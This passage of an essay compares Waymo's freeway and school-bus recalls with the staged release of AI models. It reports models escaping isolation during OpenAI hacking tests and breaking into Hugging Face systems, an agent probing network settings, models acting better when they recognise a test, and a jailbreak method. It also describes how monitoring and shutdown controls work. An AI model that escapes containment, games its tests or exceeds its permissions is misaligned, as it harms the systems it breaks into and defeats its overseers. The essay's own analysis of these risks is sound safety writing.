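Two events prompted the order: three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November. KQED places them in the following week, which fits the three entries that the recall documents date to 9 November. If the later date is right, the cars entered the closure after Waymo's latest repair.

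By 17 November Waymo had halted freeway rides everywhere, including outside California's jurisdiction. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). This was the right response, because a fault in shared software can affect cars in any state.

Two days later Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of November. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that repair on 6 November.

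Waymo says the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company calls the events largely isolated and describes recalls as a standard part of refining its technology. The absence of injuries matters, and it may reflect the cars' ability to avoid people even in the wrong lane. But eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. They are compatible with a collision chance of up to 24 per cent per entry, or possibly higher if the entries were not independent.

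To return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The burden of proof is on the company that wants to expand, whereas on the evening before Challenger's launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay. The DMV hasn't said how reliable the cars must be, though, so Waymo can't know when it has met the requirement.

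### The 95 per cent record

By September 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 270 million autonomous miles. The company says they have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury.

Waymo gets such figures by dividing its crashes by the miles its cars have driven with nobody behind the wheel, then comparing that rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The estimate is based on police crash records and traffic data. The comparison is most reliable for serious crashes, since drivers often don't report minor ones to the police. Waymo's total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths.

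A large overall reduction in crashes can hide poor performance on a small part of the driving. Suppose 5 per cent of the miles are on freeways, and human drivers have serious crashes equally often per mile on freeways and streets. If Waymo's cars are 95 per cent safer than people on streets but no safer on freeways, the overall reduction is about 90 per cent. If they are three times as dangerous as people on freeways, it is still about 80 per cent, and an outsider who saw only that figure would probably consider the system a great success.

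The average also leaves out events that don't end in a crash, so doubling the eleven autumn entries wouldn't have changed Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's headline figure measures how often people have been hurt across all driving so far, which doesn't contradict the DMV's finding of a repeated error that could hurt somebody soon.

If the cars are safer than people on freeways overall, the ban puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will make the same trip with a human driver, who can also crash in a construction zone. To weigh this risk, the DMV would need Waymo's freeway crash rate and the rates at which Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes. Until it has these figures, a restriction limited to freeways is a fair compromise, because it doesn't affect the street driving that accounts for most of Waymo's good safety record.

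### A school-bus repair that didn't hold

A repair also fell short off the freeways. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the feature that kept cars from blocking buses existed before the update but caused this behaviour only afterwards.

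Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. By then police had issued 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions had occurred. Although the repair was urgent, Waymo installed it in phases, so some cars ran with a known fault for longer.

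Waymo said the repair made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Topka (2025) of NHTSA notes in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the district had counted 19 incidents in all and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Pausing at those times would have shrunk the envelope precisely, with little loss of service, while engineers checked the repair. The NTSB is investigating two more Austin incidents from January 2026.

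Staged tests didn't resolve the problem either. Testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature quotes a school official who lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. The official said two or three more violations followed. Testing in a car park with cooperative bus drivers is a useful first step, but it probably lacks the traffic that caused the software to treat the car as being in the way.

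In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 cars, and said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and nearly a year had passed since. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, 60 per cent would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A lower rate would be progress, but would still fall short of what Waymo had told the public a year earlier.

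In both the school-bus and freeway faults, the software wrongly ranked two reasonable aims. In the first, staying out of a bus's way conflicted with waiting for children; in the second, avoiding a hazard ahead conflicted with keeping out of a closed lane. Testing each behaviour separately can miss such errors. Engineers need tests in which the aims conflict, and they need to rerun them whenever an update changes how the software predicts other people's behaviour.

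### Snow and Cruise

Waymo has been more cautious about snow. It has tested in snow with people behind the wheel, but its California ODD still excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Snow is easier to exclude than a lane closure because forecasts give some warning and snow usually affects a whole area. But planned closures also come with some notice. Waymo could have kept its cars off the affected stretches from the first day, accepting some longer journeys, until it had a record of driving past closures safely.

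Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had to retreat much further than Waymo. In August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but within days the DMV asked it to halve its fleet after the collision with a fire truck. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over was its fallback, and here it made her injuries worse. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. A California Assembly document says Cruise lost both its commercial permit and its driverless testing permit. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo lost only freeway driving, because the DMV could identify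 where the danger was and had no comparable complaint about the company's honesty.

### Evidence for a third attempt

Waymo's monitoring and its ability to retreat mostly worked. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the entries on 19 April and 18 May, and the cars had somewhere well tested to retreat to. Waymo responded less well in the autumn. Eight entries had accumulated by 6 November, and it released another update while keeping the freeways open. After two failed repairs, Waymo should have stopped freeway driving by default until somebody could explain the new entries.

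The decision to return in June is the weakest part of the record. Even a careful trial could have missed the problem if it was short. In the autumn, Waymo's service produced 11 entries in 40 days. At that rate, if the company had tested its June software for nine days on a tenth as many closures as its cars encountered in a typical nine days that autumn, the trial would have had a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A month at full scale would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but a company can't easily put a driver in every car for that long.

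Counting lane closures instead of miles would help. Favarò and colleagues mention success rates per encounter as one way to measure whether cars obey traffic rules. If test drivers and the software pass 3,000 different closures without an error, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent per closure with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a fleet that meets 100 closures a night could enter up to three closed lanes a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often human drivers enter closed lanes and how likely entering one is to hurt somebody. The DMV could settle both questions before it sees Waymo's results.

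The test drivers' interventions have to count as failures too, or the record will partly measure the drivers. Recording how early each car changes lane and how close it comes to the cones would also be useful. If cars start moving over later after an update, engineers might notice before one of them drives through the cones. Waymo could then reopen freeways first on stretches and at hours with no planned closures. A crash or a police officer can still close a lane without notice, so the cars would have to show that they can handle unplanned closures before any passengers returned.

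## Releasing general-purpose AI models in stages

California could take Waymo's cars off freeways and leave them on city streets because the two are easy to tell apart. Nobody can sort requests to a general-purpose AI model that neatly. A company that releases a model in stages gives access to more people or loosens restrictions at each stage. It mostly controls who may use the model, which tools and permissions the model has, and which safeguards apply.

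A company can separately change who uses a model, which tools the model has, and which requests a filter blocks. It might let a few security firms use a model freely while giving the public the same model with a filter that blocks requests about hacking. It might start with a model that only answers questions and later connect it to a web browser or a command line. Loosening the filter also expands the operating envelope, even if the users and tools stay the same, because the earlier record contains no answers to the requests that the filter blocked.

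### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but held back the full version because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over nine months it published four increasingly large versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

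Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes a survey in which readers rated the credibility of generated texts out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full version. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it had a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full version's output, though it thought the detector too unreliable to use alone.

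OpenAI's staged release resembled the build-up of a flight test, since the versions had a natural order and measurements informed each step. But OpenAI chose the measurements and made the decisions itself. The lack of known misuse was also weak evidence, because anyone planning serious misuse had little reason to announce it. And OpenAI couldn't take any version back, because it had published the weights, the files of parameters that let people run a model on their own computers.

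OpenAI later said it had treated GPT-2 with caution out of proportion to the model's apparent power. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says such caution makes sense if very powerful AI will arrive in one leap. The company now expects continuous progress, so it prefers to deploy in steps. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, it kept its leading models on its own servers, where it could monitor their use and withdraw access.

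### Restricted models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a new model called Mythos to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair those flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company used its own judgement, based largely on its own tests, and said that its published safety policy didn't require the restriction.

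Two successors followed in June. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to all users but limited Mythos 5 to partners in Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter cited national security but no specific concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

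Anthropic argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so treating one as grounds for withdrawal would stop all new releases. This argument is persuasive if Anthropic's account of the facts is accurate. But a demonstration on easy targets doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could do with the same jailbreak, and the government may have known something it didn't share. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process based on technical facts. A government can keep the details of an attack secret and still publish what kind of finding would lead it to withdraw a model.

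Anthropic also pulled back much further than it had to. The directive didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure that it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that companies now need to consider whether they can check users' nationality. An operator can pull back only as precisely as its controls allow, so it needs to build them in advance.

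Mythos 5 later returned for a small group. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at first. This restriction limits exposure, but outsiders can judge it only if they know what customers had to show to be approved. Both companies then widened access, and by November the public could use Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Astra had a clearer published criterion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, company leadership accepts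 or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising that framework just as Astra approached the threshold. Unlike Challenger's managers, OpenAI was adding requirements, but a limit that a company can change alone still constrains it less than one set by a regulator.

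### Reviews before release

Testing a model inside the company doesn't guarantee that it stays contained. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

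The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring it because the company had underestimated its abilities. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

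In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out what the company requires at each stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the stages like this:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work outside the isolated environment | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
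| Release | Wide use by people and organisations | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation |

A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI treats the move to staff use as a big change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before that step, staff test whether the model tries to evade restrictions and replay records of real programming work to see how it would have acted. They also check how easy the model is to monitor. Cheating is easier to catch if the model writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning.

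Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results, and outsiders test its most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from the internal stage, which is a good use of a small deployment. After release, vetted users can get more access than the public. Approved defenders have a programme called Daybreak, and life scientists have a model called Rosalind.

The new arrangements were tested in September, when an agent in training found a fault in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most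 of the delay in September came after a person had started checking, so staff also need to know in advance which alerts justify that order.

Nearly all the people who make these decisions work for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases before they continue the largest training runs, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level.

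### Safe because it can't do much

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training.

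The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

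The reason a model is safe matters more for the next model than for the ones METR judged. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, its clean record is weak evidence about a more capable successor, even if the two behave identically. One of Anthropic's arguments is that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That is a reasonable way to carry evidence across versions, but METR's reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable.

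The margin may already be thin for another risk, that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR assessed this risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With much more access than it had for its May review, METR again agreed that the risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the May review, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

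### Forecasting failures at the next scale

A test of a thousand requests can easily miss a failure that will occur every day in a product that handles a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a warning sign for language models comparable to damping in flight tests.

A model can give different answers to the same request. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a request for bomb-making instructions gets 999 refusals and one useful answer in 1,000 attempts, its elicitation probability is about 0.1 per cent. A tester who tried it once would almost certainly record a pass.

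Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log₁₀ Q(n) = C × n^(−γ),

where C and γ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. The left-hand side then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

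Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives a Q of 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest 1 per cent and 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest 0.1 per cent. The left-hand side falls from 4 to 3, a factor of three-quarters, so the forecast is:

| Requests | −log₁₀ Q | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
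| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would have less than a 1 per cent chance of revealing a failure. If the line held for all requests, 100,000 requests with one answer each would have about a 53 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer, even though no single request would be likely to produce one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a test of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

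Forecasts of the overall chance of at least one failure were rougher. With 1,000 test requests, their average error was 1.3 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20. If the forecast was 1 in 10,000, the true chance could easily be 1 in 500. Such a forecast is precise enough to warn a developer about an otherwise unexpected failure, but it isn't proof for an operator who needs a rate below 1 in 1,000.

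The experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled many complete answers to each request. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers may not match what it does with real tools.

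Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. Forecasting from a thousand tests to a billion requests means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They think the method could extend that far, but nobody has checked, so it would be safer to expand tenfold or hundredfold at a time and compare the forecast with what happens after each expansion.

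Later work estimates small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from a deliberately unsafe model, then correct for how much less likely the real model is to give them. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer half the time and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give it, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. They can estimate a probability of about that size from 500 answers, whereas sampling the real model 500 times would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer at all.

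*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure without a second model, by devoting more samples to partly written answers that appear to be heading towards that failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a better way to score estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Accuracy matters in this range because underestimates hide real dangers and overestimates waste effort.

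Developers using any of these methods still need to know what users will ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models for answers that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimated probability of such answers varied substantially between models and with the assumed mix of requests.

### Where the comparison with flight testing fails

Unlike a pilot testing an aircraft, a model faces attackers who look for its weak points. Anthropic and its partners spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. If the total was 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people trying for ten hours each could still make up to 100 discoveries, and attackers also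 share what they learn. A clean record with trusted customers is even weaker evidence, because they are chosen for being unlikely to attack.

Supporters of gradual release reply that they don't rely on the safeguards holding. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks narrow or ensure they take substantial resources to develop, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. OpenAI, like Anthropic with Mythos, wants defenders to have advanced models before attackers do. This head start helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find.

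A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 real tasks but only 1 of 10,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.11 per cent, roughly a ninth of the rate in real use. Anthropic lists test recognition among the limitations of its risk report. The company and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about why newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations are better training and awareness of the test.

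This problem is a reason to release models gradually as well as a reason not to rely on tests, because real use by a small group is harder to mistake for a test. Replaying records of real work, as OpenAI does, should help for the same reason. But a model could also behave well only while it has little authority, and a small deployment wouldn't reveal that.

Abilities can jump between versions, too. Anthropic's report lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation, and OpenAI's failure to monitor its July model shows the consequences a wrong guess can have. This is Robert Trager's objection that a new system may differ too much from the last one. The usual reply is to release more often so that each version differs less, but more frequent public releases wouldn't have helped in July, because the jump came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

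OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed levels of ability. These limits would move as confidence grows. The proposal addresses the jump in ability during training, when it happens. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

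A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-2. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Defenders of open release can fairly argue that it lets many more researchers find and fix faults. A developer can get some of that benefit by first offering the model on its own servers, but before publishing the weights it needs evidence about what anyone could do with the model without safeguards.

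### Users who widen the envelope themselves

Users, as well as companies, can expand an AI system's operating envelope. A coding agent normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but its user can turn off these requests without a review board's approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions of experience.

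The agent also worked for longer without a break, with the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work time rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

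Watching is a sensible way to supervise something that usually works, but a user's own record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a disaster are compatible with a rate of one disaster in every 250. At that rate, someone who runs 20 sessions a week could expect one about every three months. In many of the 750 sessions, a person also approved each step, so those sessions don't show what the agent would have done alone.

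Developers can leave users this freedom and still set an outer limit. An agent could run tests unattended, for example, but always ask before it deletes a database. OpenAI generally requires its own staff to use its coding agent with Auto-Review, a program that sends actions that look risky back to the user.
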